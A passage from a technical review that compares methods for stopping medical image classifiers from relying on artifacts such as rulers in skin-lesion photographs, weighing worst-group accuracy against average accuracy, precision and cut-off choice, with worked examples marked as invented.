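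Last-layer retraining reused images from the network's own training set, because holding some back would have left less data for the other methods. On every data set except Follicles, it had eight images per group, 32 in all, and in most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly. On Follicles it had 93 per group, and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly. Last-layer retraining had the best worst-group accuracy of any method there. However, the Follicles test set has only about 150 images, and worst-group accuracy is a coarse measure on it, as the four-way tie at 66.7% shows.

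The third choice, training the ResNet-18s from random weights, affects every method. Most of the earlier results came from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. Features learned from 800 images are likely to be poor, and last-layer retraining cannot improve them.

CFKD had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender trained on a version of the data with equal groups. They justify this as a stand-in for a human expert, which is reasonable, but the teacher's answers gave CFKD information from many more minority images. A human teacher would also be slow. The study generated four altered images for each training and validation image, or 4,000 per data set of 1,000. At ten seconds each, that is 11 hours of an expert's time. The clinic's 10,000 images would take 111 hours, compared with 28 to label every ruler.

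Bender also introduced CFKD, with other colleagues, in 2023, and both researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper on it. That does not make the numbers wrong, and they published their code. But researchers tend to run a method better when they know it well, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

### Choosing a model with two validation images

The tiny validation sets made model selection hard for every method except CFKD. For CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the stopping epoch by how often the teacher agreed that an altered image had changed class, which requires no group labels. For the other four methods, they used group-balanced validation accuracy. With only two validation images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with 50% true accuracy on the group gets both images right 25% of the time. Among 20 such models with independent errors, at least one gets both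 right 99.7% of the time.

This matters most for methods with many settings. P-ClArC can remove the concept vector at any layer of the network. On asymmetric Blond, validation accuracy was highest at the first layer and test accuracy at the sixth, so selecting the layer by validation accuracy gave a worse model than the sixth layer would have. Delzer and Bender think Group DRO was steadier partly because they tuned only its weight decay. When there are few validation images, a method with one setting may therefore be a better choice than a stronger method with many.

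### Labels from clustered heatmaps

The runs above used correct group labels. Delzer and Bender repeated them with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the reason for the classifier's answer:

1. For every image, compute a heatmap of how much each part of the image, or each feature in a chosen layer, contributed to the answer.
2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbors, with a stronger link for a closer match.
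3. Use the eigenvectors of the resulting graph to give every image a few coordinates, so that images with similar heatmaps are close together.
4. Find clusters, within each class, and have a person decide which of them rely on the artifact.

The quality of the labels varied greatly. On Squares, at least 82% of the images in every labeled group belonged there. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that has 10, and only 20% of the 30 belonged there. It gave no usable labels for asymmetric Smiling or either version of Blond, and it worked for only one of the two classes in symmetric Camelyon17.

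The table compares the results with correct labels and with SpRAy labels on the five remaining data sets. Label precision is the share of correctly labeled images in the worst of the four labeled groups.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Label precision | Last layer, correct labels | Last layer, SpRAy | Group DRO, correct labels | Group DRO, SpRAy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 49.0 |
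| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 20.0 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 40.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 38.6 |
| Follicles | 63.4 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 59.3 |

Group DRO lost 37 points on asymmetric Camelyon17 and ended up below the uncorrected model, while last-layer retraining lost three. On symmetric Smiling, Group DRO gained 36 points with much worse labels. That gain must be due to luck in training or model selection, and bad luck could also explain part of the Camelyon17 drop. RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy on symmetric Squares rose from 53.6% to 75.2% even though nearly all the labels stayed the same. Differences of 20 points between single runs in this study are therefore weak evidence.

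Some of SpRAy's failures would be useful to a clinic. In symmetric Camelyon17, it separated a few images with a black bar across them, which occurred in only one class. In Blond, it often grouped people by background color. The bar and the background color are both possible shortcuts that nobody had set out to study, so the clinic could use SpRAy to look for artifacts it had not thought of, even if it uses another method to label the rulers.

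The labels took a lot of work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so after trying many layers and settings, Delzer and Bender mostly drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. They doubt that someone who did not already know the artifact could get the same results.

They also write that they know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy apart from labeling by hand. This seems too pessimistic for an artifact that people can see. The nearest-prototype method needs 40 labeled images, and a person can label all 1,000 images in one of these data sets in under three hours.

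### Rulers in skin images and devices in chest X-rays

Nadir and colleagues compared SpurCon with other methods on real rulers and real medical devices, using labels predicted by the nearest prototype. SpurCon trains a small network on top of a frozen medical image encoder, using weighted pairs of images. Pairs from the same patient with the same diagnosis get a weight of 4 if their ruler labels differ and 2 if they match. Pairs that share only a diagnosis get a weight of 1. In a test on synthetic images, these weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 60.3% for equal weights.

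The plain and weighted classifiers in the table are logistic regressions on the same frozen features. The weighted one uses inverse-frequency group weights. Contrastive adapters, an earlier method, also train a small network on frozen features.

| | Rulers, ISIC 2020: worst group (%) | Average (%) | AUC (%) | Devices, CheXpert: worst group (%) | Average (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
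| Plain classifier | 0.0 | 98.2 | 86.3 | 35.6 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Weighted classifier | 58.6 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 51.0 | 91.4 | 87.2 | 57.3 | 71.1 | 78.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 26.9 | 61.2 | 85.8 | 58.6 | 69.3 | 75.5 |
| Contrastive adapters | 24.6 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 72.0 |
| SpurCon | 65.0 | 80.3 | 84.8 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 88.9 |

The plain classifier's 98.2% and 0% in the first row are what it would score by calling every lesion benign, since 6,230 of the 6,345 test lesions are benign. These scores therefore don't establish a severe ruler problem. With an AUC of 86.3%, the classifier still ranked cancers above benign lesions fairly well, so its cut-off was far too high for a disease this rare. Weighting the groups fixed the cut-off and slightly lowered the AUC. Rulers are weak evidence of cancer in this collection, and most of the improvement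 here probably comes from correcting for class imbalance.

CheXpert is a real shortcut problem, because nearly all the training scans with a collapsed lung show a device. In the test set, each class has roughly equal numbers of scans with and without a device. The weights raised the AUC on this set from 69.0% to 88.8%. Moving a cut-off cannot change the AUC, so the classifier must have used different features.

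The weighted classifier came within two points of SpurCon on CheXpert and beat three more elaborate methods by at least 12 points. It trains only a logistic regression, so the clinic could try it first with little compute. But the comparison favors the frozen features, because Nadir and colleagues ran Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining on a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, with an implementation designed for Waterbirds. The gap may therefore reflect medical pretraining more than the choice of method. The comparison did not include Group DRO.

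Last-layer retraining probably also had too few images on ISIC. The validation set has about 24 images labeled as malignant and containing a ruler, so a balanced subset of it would have fewer than 100 images.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares a new method with Group DRO and Just Train Twice on data sets that include ISIC and CheXpert. It uses the recommended settings for the older methods without tuning them to the data. Group DRO's results depend heavily on weight decay and stopping time, so an untuned run is a poor measure of how well it can perform.

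Versions of a method that share a name can perform very differently. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compares three ways of balancing the groups when refitting the final layer: discarding images, repeating them and weighting the loss. The choice strongly affected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but barely changed average accuracy.

### When the groups are guesses

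*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when hospitals do not record the information needed to form groups. Its groups are mostly based on patient characteristics and imaging conditions, such as age, sex and camera, but missing ruler labels pose the same problem. The paper tests each method with and without CAPRA, which predicts the group information from the image and uses a small labeled set to correct the predicted probabilities.

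| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Retina photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, rough guesses | 51.5 | 20.5 | 48.1 |
| Group DRO with CAPRA | 69.9 | 33.2 | 61.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.3 | 27.6 | 61.5 |
| Just Train Twice with CAPRA | 73.2 | 41.0 | 66.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.7 | 26.8 | 77.7 |
| Last-layer retraining with CAPRA | 70.4 | 28.0 | 74.5 |

(The skin task has seven classes, which helps to explain the low figures in that column.)

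Group DRO with rough guesses at the groups did worst on all three data sets, and it gained 13 to 18 points from better group information. Last-layer retraining gained at most five points and lost three on the X-rays. Along with the Camelyon17 result, this suggests that Group DRO is the riskier choice when the labels are doubtful. Li and colleagues note that Group DRO is less suited to missing group information than the other methods.

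### The 2023 benchmark

*Change is Hard*, the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is older than these studies but much larger. They trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 data sets, four of them medical. They sorted the data sets by their main problem: a spurious correlation, an uneven mix of attributes, an uneven mix of classes, or attributes missing from the training data.

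Existing methods consistently improved worst-group accuracy over ERM only for spurious correlations and class imbalance. A separate experiment balanced either the data used to learn the features or the data used to fit the final classifier. Balancing the classifier's data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance. It had no effect for uneven attributes and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when attributes were missing. Balancing the data used to learn the features changed worst-group accuracy by about a point or less in every case.

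The table shows selected results obtained without any attribute labels, even for validation. Methods that normally balance groups had to balance classes instead.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CheXpert | CXRMultisite | MIMIC-CXR | Mean of 12 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7 | 50.1 | 68.6 | 59.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 60.4 | 57.9 | 64.9 | 60.1 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 74.3 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
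| Group DRO, with classes as groups | 74.7 | 59.2 | 67.4 | 64.5 |
| ERM, then a class-balanced classifier | 74.6 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 66.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 75.8 | 60.8 | 67.1 | 66.2 |

On CheXpert, sampling the classes equally did as well as Group DRO and nearly as well as last-layer retraining. This version of CheXpert mainly suffers from class imbalance, and its groups do not involve devices, so the figures are not comparable with SpurCon's. CXRMultisite, a collection of chest X-rays, does contain a spurious correlation, and its smallest group is 0.2% of the training set. No method in the table passed 62% there, which fits the earlier point that weighting the classes leaves the odds ratio between artifact and class unchanged. On MIMIC-CXR, none of the 20 methods beat ERM by more than a tenth of a point.

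Yang and colleagues also found that choosing models by worst-class accuracy, which needs no attribute labels, lowered average worst-group accuracy by less than two points compared with choosing them by worst-group accuracy. They rightly call this striking, since earlier work found losses of more than 20 points from choosing by average accuracy. But the result comes from their mix of data sets and may not hold for the ruler data, where classifying by the ruler alone scores 90% on both classes.

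Researchers still use this benchmark. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), for example, takes its CheXpert baselines from it, including 74.5% for Group DRO with group labels. The nearest thing to a successor is *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing many methods when the source of the data is correlated with the class. Its experiments use six data sets, several of them text, reduced to between 1,697 and 62,120 examples with a deliberately added correlation.

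One of its results is similar to the 2023 study's. Backdoor adjustment, a method designed for this kind of correlation, had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on three of five data sets, by 31 points in one case. The comparison used the method's default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

### Matching the method to the labels and the smallest group

Generated images can also supply the balanced data for last-layer retraining. *SAGE* (2026) compares generated sets with balanced sets of real images. The real images gave better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (89.7% against at most 88.6%), but the best generated sets did better on MetaShift (73.4% against 69.5%) and CelebA (82.6% against 62.8%). The CelebA result for real images is far below the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported, because the comparison left out their repeated draws and $\ell_1$ penalty. Real images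 with a proper penalty are still the safer choice unless the clinic has almost none.

The table below summarizes the evidence. Its first column counts all the clinic's images in the smallest group, before any split into training and test sets. The boundaries are rules of thumb from the arithmetic in earlier sections, and no study has tested the whole scheme. The clinic has 100 malignant lesions without a ruler and can label its images, so it would start in the bottom row with the weighted classifier and move to Group DRO only if that doesn't perform well enough.

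| Images in the smallest group | Reliable artifact labels for all training images | Labels for a held-out set only | No artifact labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Collect the missing images. Otherwise crop out the artifact, or use compositional risk minimization if the other three groups are present. | Collect the missing images, or crop out the artifact. | Counterfactual distillation, if an expert can judge the altered images |
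| Fewer than 20 | Keep them for testing, and train as if the group were empty. | The same | The same as for no images, after labeling enough images to test the result |
| 20 to 50 | Weighted classifier on frozen features from a medical encoder, with capped weights and cross-validation | Last-layer retraining with a strong penalty and cross-validation | Label the rarer class by hand, then refit the final layer. |
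| More than 50 | Weighted classifier or subsampling first, then Group DRO with strong weight decay | Last-layer retraining | Label about 260 validation images, then use automatic feature reweighting or Just Train Twice. |

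## What the worst-group gain costs in average accuracy

Retraining usually raises a classifier's accuracy on its worst group and lowers its average accuracy. The change in average accuracy depends on how common each group is where the clinic uses the classifier. With the same four group accuracies, the average can fall by four points in one place and rise by eight in another.

### The ruler data before and after retraining

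The table gives invented accuracies for the clinic's classifier, measured on images in the clinic's own proportions.

| Group | Images | Before (%) | After (%) | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler | 8,100 | 99 | 93 | 8,019 | 7,533 |
| Benign, ruler | 900 | 80 | 90 | 720 | 810 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 100 | 40 | 82 | 40 | 82 |
| Malignant, ruler | 900 | 95 | 90 | 855 | 810 |
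| Total | 10,000 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 9,634 | 9,235 |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 82%, and average accuracy falls by four points. Most of the loss comes from the benign lesions without a ruler. Their accuracy drops by only six points, but the group is so large that this means 486 more misclassified images.

If doctors keep using rulers as before, the retrained classifier makes more errors of both kinds. It finds 892 of the 1,000 cancers instead of 895 and raises 657 false alarms instead of 261. So the clinic cannot justify retraining on the grounds that missed cancers matter more than false alarms, unless the mix of images changes or some cancers matter more than others.

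If no images contain rulers, retraining raises sensitivity from 40% to 82% and lowers specificity from 99% to 93%. In 10,000 images with the usual 1,000 cancers, the retrained classifier finds 420 more cancers and raises 540 more false alarms. Average accuracy falls from 93.1% to 91.9% because it counts both kinds of error equally and benign lesions are nine times as common as cancers.

### Accuracy under any mix of groups

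Average accuracy depends on the mix of groups in the same way as the mean loss did earlier. If group $g$ makes up a share $\beta_g$ of the images at deployment and the classifier is right on a fraction $A_g$ of it, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g \beta_g A_g$$

For the ruler data, three numbers determine the shares: the malignancy rate $\pi$, the fraction $r_0$ of benign lesions with a ruler and the fraction $r_1$ of malignant lesions with one. Putting the changes in the four group accuracies ($-6$, $+10$, $+42$ and $-5$ points) into the sum gives the change in average accuracy:

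$$(1-\pi)(16\,r_0 - 6) + \pi\,(42 - 47\,r_1)$$

The table shows the formula's results for four settings, all with 10% malignancy. Each pair of numbers gives the values before and after retraining. Counts are per 10,000 images.

| Use of rulers | Average accuracy (%) | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 96.3 → 92.4 | 895 → 892 | 261 → 657 |
| Never | 93.1 → 91.9 | 400 → 820 | 90 → 630 |
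| 18% of lesions, whatever the diagnosis | 91.0 → 91.6 | 499 → 834 | 398 → 679 |
| Always | 81.5 → 90.0 | 950 → 900 | 1,800 → 900 |

When rulers are equally common in both classes, retraining raises average accuracy if more than about 12% of lesions have one.

The formula assumes that each group's accuracy stays the same in the new setting. This assumption may fail if the other hospital has a different camera or different rulers. If it holds, the retrained classifier is at least 82% accurate on any mixture of the four groups, while the old one's accuracy could fall to 40%.

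Published averages also depend on the mix of groups used to compute them. In results that Park and colleagues collected, replacing ERM with Group DRO lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 91.4% but raised it on Waterbirds from 84.1% to 88.8%. The Waterbirds test set is balanced, so minority groups count for far more in those averages than in the 97.3% from Sagawa and colleagues, who weighted the groups by their training proportions.

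### Where the loss comes from

A simplified example separates two of the causes. Suppose a lesion's appearance gives a single number $x$, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 around −1 for benign lesions and +1 for malignant ones, with or without a ruler. The log-odds of malignancy (the logarithm of the odds) are then a sum of three terms:

- $2x$ from the lesion.
- $+2.2$ if there is a ruler and $-2.2$ if there is none, because rulers are nine times as common on cancers and $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$.
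- $-2.2$ from the malignancy rate, because the odds are 1 to 9.

The best classifier for the clinic's current images adds all three terms and predicts cancer when the sum is above zero. The table compares it with two classifiers that ignore the ruler.

| Accuracy (%) | Benign, no ruler | Benign, ruler | Malignant, no ruler | Malignant, ruler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and ruler, 10% malignancy | 99.9 | 84.1 | 11.6 | 84.1 | 96.2 |
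| Lesion only, 10% malignancy | 98.2 | 98.2 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 93.0 |
| Lesion only, 50% malignancy | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

Average accuracy falls by 3.2 points when the model stops using the ruler. No training method can avoid this loss on the original mix, because the ruler was informative there. Balancing the groups also raises the malignancy rate from 10% to 50%, which lowers average accuracy by another 8.9 points. The clinic can reverse this second loss, but doing so lowers accuracy on the cancers.

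Subsampling also lowers average accuracy because it discards images. In Seo and Han's *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024), subsampling had an average accuracy of 87.3% on Waterbirds and reweighting had 95.1%, though their worst-group accuracies were almost the same (86.5% and 86.1%).

The remaining cause is strong regularization, which lowered Group DRO's average accuracy by 0.6 to 4.2 points in the 2019 experiments. The same weight decay raised ERM's average accuracy on CelebA by a point, so the loss comes from combining strong regularization with Group DRO, which favors the small groups over the large ones.

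### Correcting for the class balance

Yang and colleagues write the probability of a class as a product of three terms, one for the features that define the class, one for the attributes and one for the class's overall frequency. Balancing the four groups is meant to remove the attribute term, here the ruler's, but it also changes the class frequency.

To restore the real frequency, the clinic can adjust the network's log-odds of malignancy, $z$. If $\pi_t$ is the malignancy rate in the balanced training data and $\pi_d$ is the rate at deployment, the corrected value is

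$$z' = z - \ln\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} + \ln\frac{\pi_d}{1-\pi_d}$$

With $\pi_t = 0.5$ and $\pi_d = 0.1$, this subtracts 2.2 from the log-odds, so a predicted probability of 50% becomes 10%, 90% becomes 50%, and 99% becomes 92%.

The correction assumes that only the class frequencies differ between training and deployment. However, half of the cancers in the balanced data have a ruler, compared with 90% at the clinic. This difference does no harm if the network ignores rulers, but if it still uses them, subtracting a constant cannot fix the probabilities. The correction also assumes that the network's outputs are accurate probabilities for the balanced data, which is not true of an overconfident network.

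The correction needs extra care with group DRO because the group weights change during training. If the malignant groups end up with 70% of the weight, the correction is about 3.0 instead of 2.2, and even that assumes the final weights applied throughout training. It is safer to choose the correction on validation images in their natural proportions, so that the mean predicted probability matches the real malignancy rate.

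After correcting the probabilities, the clinic still has to choose a cut-off for referral. In the simplified example, using the corrected probabilities with a 50% cut-off raises average accuracy from 84.1% to 93.0% but lowers sensitivity from 84.1% to 46.1%. A 50% cut-off treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed cancer is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should refer every lesion with a corrected probability above $1/(1+k)$. For $k = 9$ the cut-off is 10%, which selects the same lesions as a 50% cut-off on the uncorrected probabilities. With that cut-off, the clinic can show doctors the corrected probabilities and keep the 84.1% sensitivity.

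### How much a change of cut-off can achieve

If some of the trade-off comes from the cut-off, the clinic might get part of the worst-group gain without retraining. Seo and Han tested this with class-specific scaling, which multiplies a trained network's score for each class by a constant and picks the class with the highest result. With two classes, this amounts to moving the cut-off. They choose the constants on validation images with artifact labels, which takes seconds.

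Their main tables can mislead because they tune the constants separately for each measure. For ERM on CelebA, they list a worst-group accuracy of 82.8% and an average of 95.8%, but no single cut-off gives both. An appendix reports the two measures for the same cut-off, chosen to maximize worst-group accuracy:

| Accuracy (%) | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
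|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5 | 95.5 | 76.3 | 97.2 |
| ERM, scaled | 82.1 | 92.2 | 81.6 | 97.2 |
| Group DRO | 88.4 | 93.2 | 88.0 | 95.8 |
| Group DRO, scaled | 89.7 | 93.7 | 89.1 | 96.4 |

On CelebA, moving the cut-off accounts for 88% of the worst-group gain from ERM to Group DRO. Blond people are a minority there, so ERM's cut-off is too strict for them. On Waterbirds, moving the cut-off accounts for only 45% of the gain.

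Adjusting a single cut-off helps less when the two minority groups are in different classes and the classifier depends heavily on the artifact. A lower cut-off finds more cancers without a ruler but causes more false alarms on benign lesions with one. In the simplified example, adjusting the cut-off can raise the worst-group accuracy of the classifier that uses both the lesion and the ruler to at most 46.1%.

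Separate cut-offs for images with and without the artifact work better than a single one. In the simplified example, adding 4.4 to the log-odds of every image without a ruler gives 84.1% accuracy in all four groups. Seo and Han used a second network to detect the artifact and chose a cut-off for each case. On CelebA, the ERM network then reached 88.4% worst-group and 92.4% average accuracy, even with a detector trained on 0.1% of the training images (about 160). Both figures are close to Group DRO's, but every new image must go through the detector, whereas Group DRO needs artifact labels only during training and tuning.

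The choice of cut-off matters after retraining too. When Seo and Han tuned Group DRO's cut-off on CelebA for average accuracy instead, the average rose only from 93.7% to 93.9%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.9%.

To compare methods without depending on one cut-off, Seo and Han propose robust coverage. For each level of average accuracy, they find the highest worst-group accuracy that any cut-off can reach while keeping average accuracy at or above that level, and they average the results. On CelebA, Group DRO scores 87.3%, ERM 83.0% and Just Train Twice 77.3%. Just Train Twice has much better worst-group accuracy than ERM before scaling, but ERM offers better trade-offs once the cut-offs can vary.

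Seo and Han acknowledge that scaling does not teach the network better features, and suggest that existing training methods may not either. They may be right about some of the CelebA gains, but weighting the groups also raised the AUC on the CheXpert scans with devices, and a new cut-off leaves the AUC unchanged. The clinic should plot worst-group against average accuracy over a range of cut-offs for both the old and the retrained classifier. If the curves coincide, changing the old classifier's cut-off would work about as well as retraining.

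### Making the better groups worse

A method can also narrow the gap between groups by lowering accuracy in the better-off groups without raising it in the worst one. Lawyers and philosophers call this leveling down. In the ruler data, a classifier that is right 40% of the time in every group has no gap, but it is worse than the old classifier in three groups and no better in the fourth.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many fairness methods lower accuracy even for the group that was worse off. They trained facial-attribute classifiers on CelebA with several published methods meant to make accuracy more equal between men and women. The gap narrowed, but accuracy fell in both groups.

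The proposed explanation resembles the earlier one for Group DRO's failure without regularization: once a network fits its training images, its training errors are already nearly equal across groups, so a rule requiring them to be equal changes little. But anything that damages the network, such as gradient noise or unsuitable synthetic images, can still narrow the gap between groups on new images.

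*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces leveling down to maximizing accuracy while requiring equality between groups. Lowering performance for the better-off group often meets that requirement with the least loss of accuracy.

Group DRO does not require equal accuracy across groups. The objective allows a better group's accuracy to fall, but that drop does not improve the objective by itself. In the ruler example, two groups lose accuracy while the worst group gains 42 points, so the result is a trade-off between groups rather than pure leveling down.

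Zietlow and colleagues tested groups formed by crossing gender with the class, but they did not test Group DRO. Their method generates new images for whichever group does worst on held-out data. On average over 32 attributes, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% and lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. With groups defined by gender alone, generating images for everyone slightly improved both measures. They conclude that the trade-off is real for groups that combine an attribute with the class.

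They recommend judging a classifier by its worst group's error rate, not by the difference between groups, and collecting more data for that group. By this standard, the clinic should reject any retrained classifier that has narrowed the gap between groups but is no more accurate on cancers photographed without a ruler.

### Worst-group accuracy and precision

Raising worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of alarms that are cancers. In the ruler data, precision falls from 77.4% (895 of 1,156 alarms) to 57.6% (892 of 1,549).

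Worst-group accuracy does not capture this because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it is a form of recall. It measures the share of a group's images that the classifier gets right. False alarms come from the groups of the other class, and a very large group can produce many of them with a small loss of accuracy. The six-point drop on benign lesions without a ruler adds 486 false alarms, more than half the number of cancers found.

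This gets worse when fewer lesions are malignant. If 1% of lesions are malignant and none has a ruler, precision falls from 29% to 11%, so about nine in ten alarms from the retrained classifier are false.

This conflict does not always occur, though Yang and colleagues, who found it in their benchmark, call it fundamental. In their Waterbirds results, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.6% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 70.9%. Half of the landbirds in that test set are on water, so a network that no longer misclassifies them as waterbirds produces fewer false positives. Likewise, if every lesion had a ruler, retraining the clinic's classifier would raise precision from 35% to 50%.

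They also list calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, among the measures that conflict with worst-group accuracy. This appears to be a mistake, because lower calibration error is better, so the negative correlation they report means the two measures improve together.

### Which patients the clinic should optimize for

The argument for keeping the old classifier is that it should be judged by how it performs on the clinic's actual patients. If rulers keep appearing on the same kinds of lesion, retraining adds 396 false alarms per 10,000 images, some of which will lead to unnecessary biopsies. Yang and colleagues accept that a user may want the highest overall accuracy regardless of spurious correlations, and that methods like these could then cause harm.

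Retraining is useful because the mix can change without warning, such as when a new doctor measures every lesion or patients start sending their own photographs. As a rough calculation, suppose a missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms. For every 10,000 images with rulers used as now, retraining adds three missed cancers and 396 false alarms, which is as bad as 426 false alarms. For every 10,000 images without rulers, it prevents the equivalent of 3,660 false alarms. Retraining therefore reduces total harm once about 10% of the images come from a place that never uses rulers. If the two errors are equally bad, it doesn't reduce total harm in either setting.

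Even with the mix unchanged, the two classifiers find different cancers. The retrained one finds 42 more in images without a ruler and 45 fewer in images with one. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so they may well catch many of the 45 themselves. The other 42 had not looked suspicious enough to measure, and a second opinion is most useful for those. A count of cancers found treats both kinds equally, so to choose between the classifiers, the clinic would need to know how often its doctors already catch each kind.

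## Checking whether the retrained classifier still uses the artifact

In the ruler data, the retrained classifier correctly classifies 93% of benign lesions without a ruler and 90% of those with one. It detects 82% of cancers without a ruler and 90% of those with one. Within each class, it labels lesions malignant more often when the picture contains a ruler, so it may still use the ruler a little. But if doctors tend to measure the lesions that look most like cancer, a classifier that ignores rulers could produce the same four figures.

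Group accuracies cannot show whether the classifier still uses the ruler, because the images with and without a ruler show different lesions. For example, if the cancers that doctors measure are harder to recognize, a classifier could use the ruler to make up the difference and score the same on both groups. *BiasFlow* (2026) similarly notes that high worst-group accuracy does not by itself guarantee that a network's features have become insensitive to the misleading attribute.

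### The same lesion with and without a ruler

The most direct check is to add a ruler to an image and see whether the prediction changes. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, did this with 130 lesions from Heidelberg University, 23 malignant and 107 benign. Each lesion had two images, one with surgical ink markings and one without. No comparable public dataset existed for rulers, so they pasted rulers onto the unmarked images. An earlier study had found no statistically significant difference between pasted rulers and real ones.

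They trained on 35,574 ISIC images and deliberately strengthened the bias. For the ruler experiment, they removed the images of benign lesions with a ruler and duplicated those of malignant lesions with a ruler 18 times, with random alterations. They tested forms of bias unlearning, but not Group DRO. In bias unlearning, a second output tries to detect the ruler from the network's features, and training changes the features until that output fails. The table gives the AUC for each method, averaged over six runs.

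| AUC | Ruler experiment: plain images | Ruler added | Ink experiment: plain images | Ink markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.999 | 0.831 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.997 | 0.874 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| Hybrid of the two | 0.999 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.949 |

This collection has 2,461 possible pairs of one cancer and one benign lesion. The ordinary network ranked two or three pairs wrongly on the plain images and about 416 after the researchers added rulers. The best unlearning method cut the errors on the images with rulers to about 103, so it reduced the effect of the ruler without removing it. It did this even though the training data had no benign lesions with a ruler, which weighting cannot make up for.

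AUC can miss the effect of a ruler, however, if every test image contains one, because a ruler that raises every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. In the simplified example of the previous section, the classifier that uses both the lesion and the ruler has an AUC of 0.921 whether none of the images has a ruler or all of them do. But adding a ruler raises its predicted log-odds of malignancy by 4.4, which changes its classification of 16% of benign lesions and 73% of cancers.

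The clinic should therefore compare predictions image by image:

1. Take images without a ruler from patients the network has not seen. Nobody needs to know the diagnoses, so new photographs will do.
2. Cut rulers of several designs out of other photographs and paste one beside each lesion without covering it.
3. Make a control copy of each image with something harmless of the same size in the same place, such as a strip of blank paper.
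4. Run the old and the retrained classifier on all three versions. Record the change in log-odds and any change in the answer, along with its direction.

The control matters because any large edit can change a network's score. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, tested an automated method that looks for shortcuts by editing images. The method wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, when it compared them with trivial pixel changes, but flagged none when it compared them with harmless edits of the same kind.

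Log-odds are worth recording because a classifier that uses several shortcuts can give the same answer when one of them is changed. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs with the help of eight artificial shortcuts. Changing one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured the change in score found all eight.

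The direction of the change in a class's accuracy shows whether the artifact favors that class. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted a transparent watermark onto every ImageNet validation image. A standard network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on the carton class rose by 40 points. Many carton photographs in the training set had a watermark and none in the validation set did, so ordinary validation had not revealed the shortcut.

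Some artifacts, such as the direction from which an X-ray was taken, can't be pasted onto an image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a generative model to redraw each test scan from another view. As the experiment made view a better predictor of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the training data, the classifiers' AUC fell toward chance on the redrawn scans and declined more slowly on the original scans.

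If pasted rulers change the classifier's answer on benign lesions to malignant about three percentage points more often than control strips do, the classifier still uses the ruler, which explains the clinic's three-point gap between benign lesions with and without one. If rulers and strips have the same effect, the gap comes from the lesions. With no changed answers in 300 images, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, at least for pasted rulers. Photographing 50 lesions with and without a ruler would show whether real rulers have the same effect.

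### A test set with the correlation reversed

Inserting one artifact at a time can miss a network that combines weak evidence from several. A test set that reverses the artifacts' training correlations with the labels can check for reliance on all of them at once.

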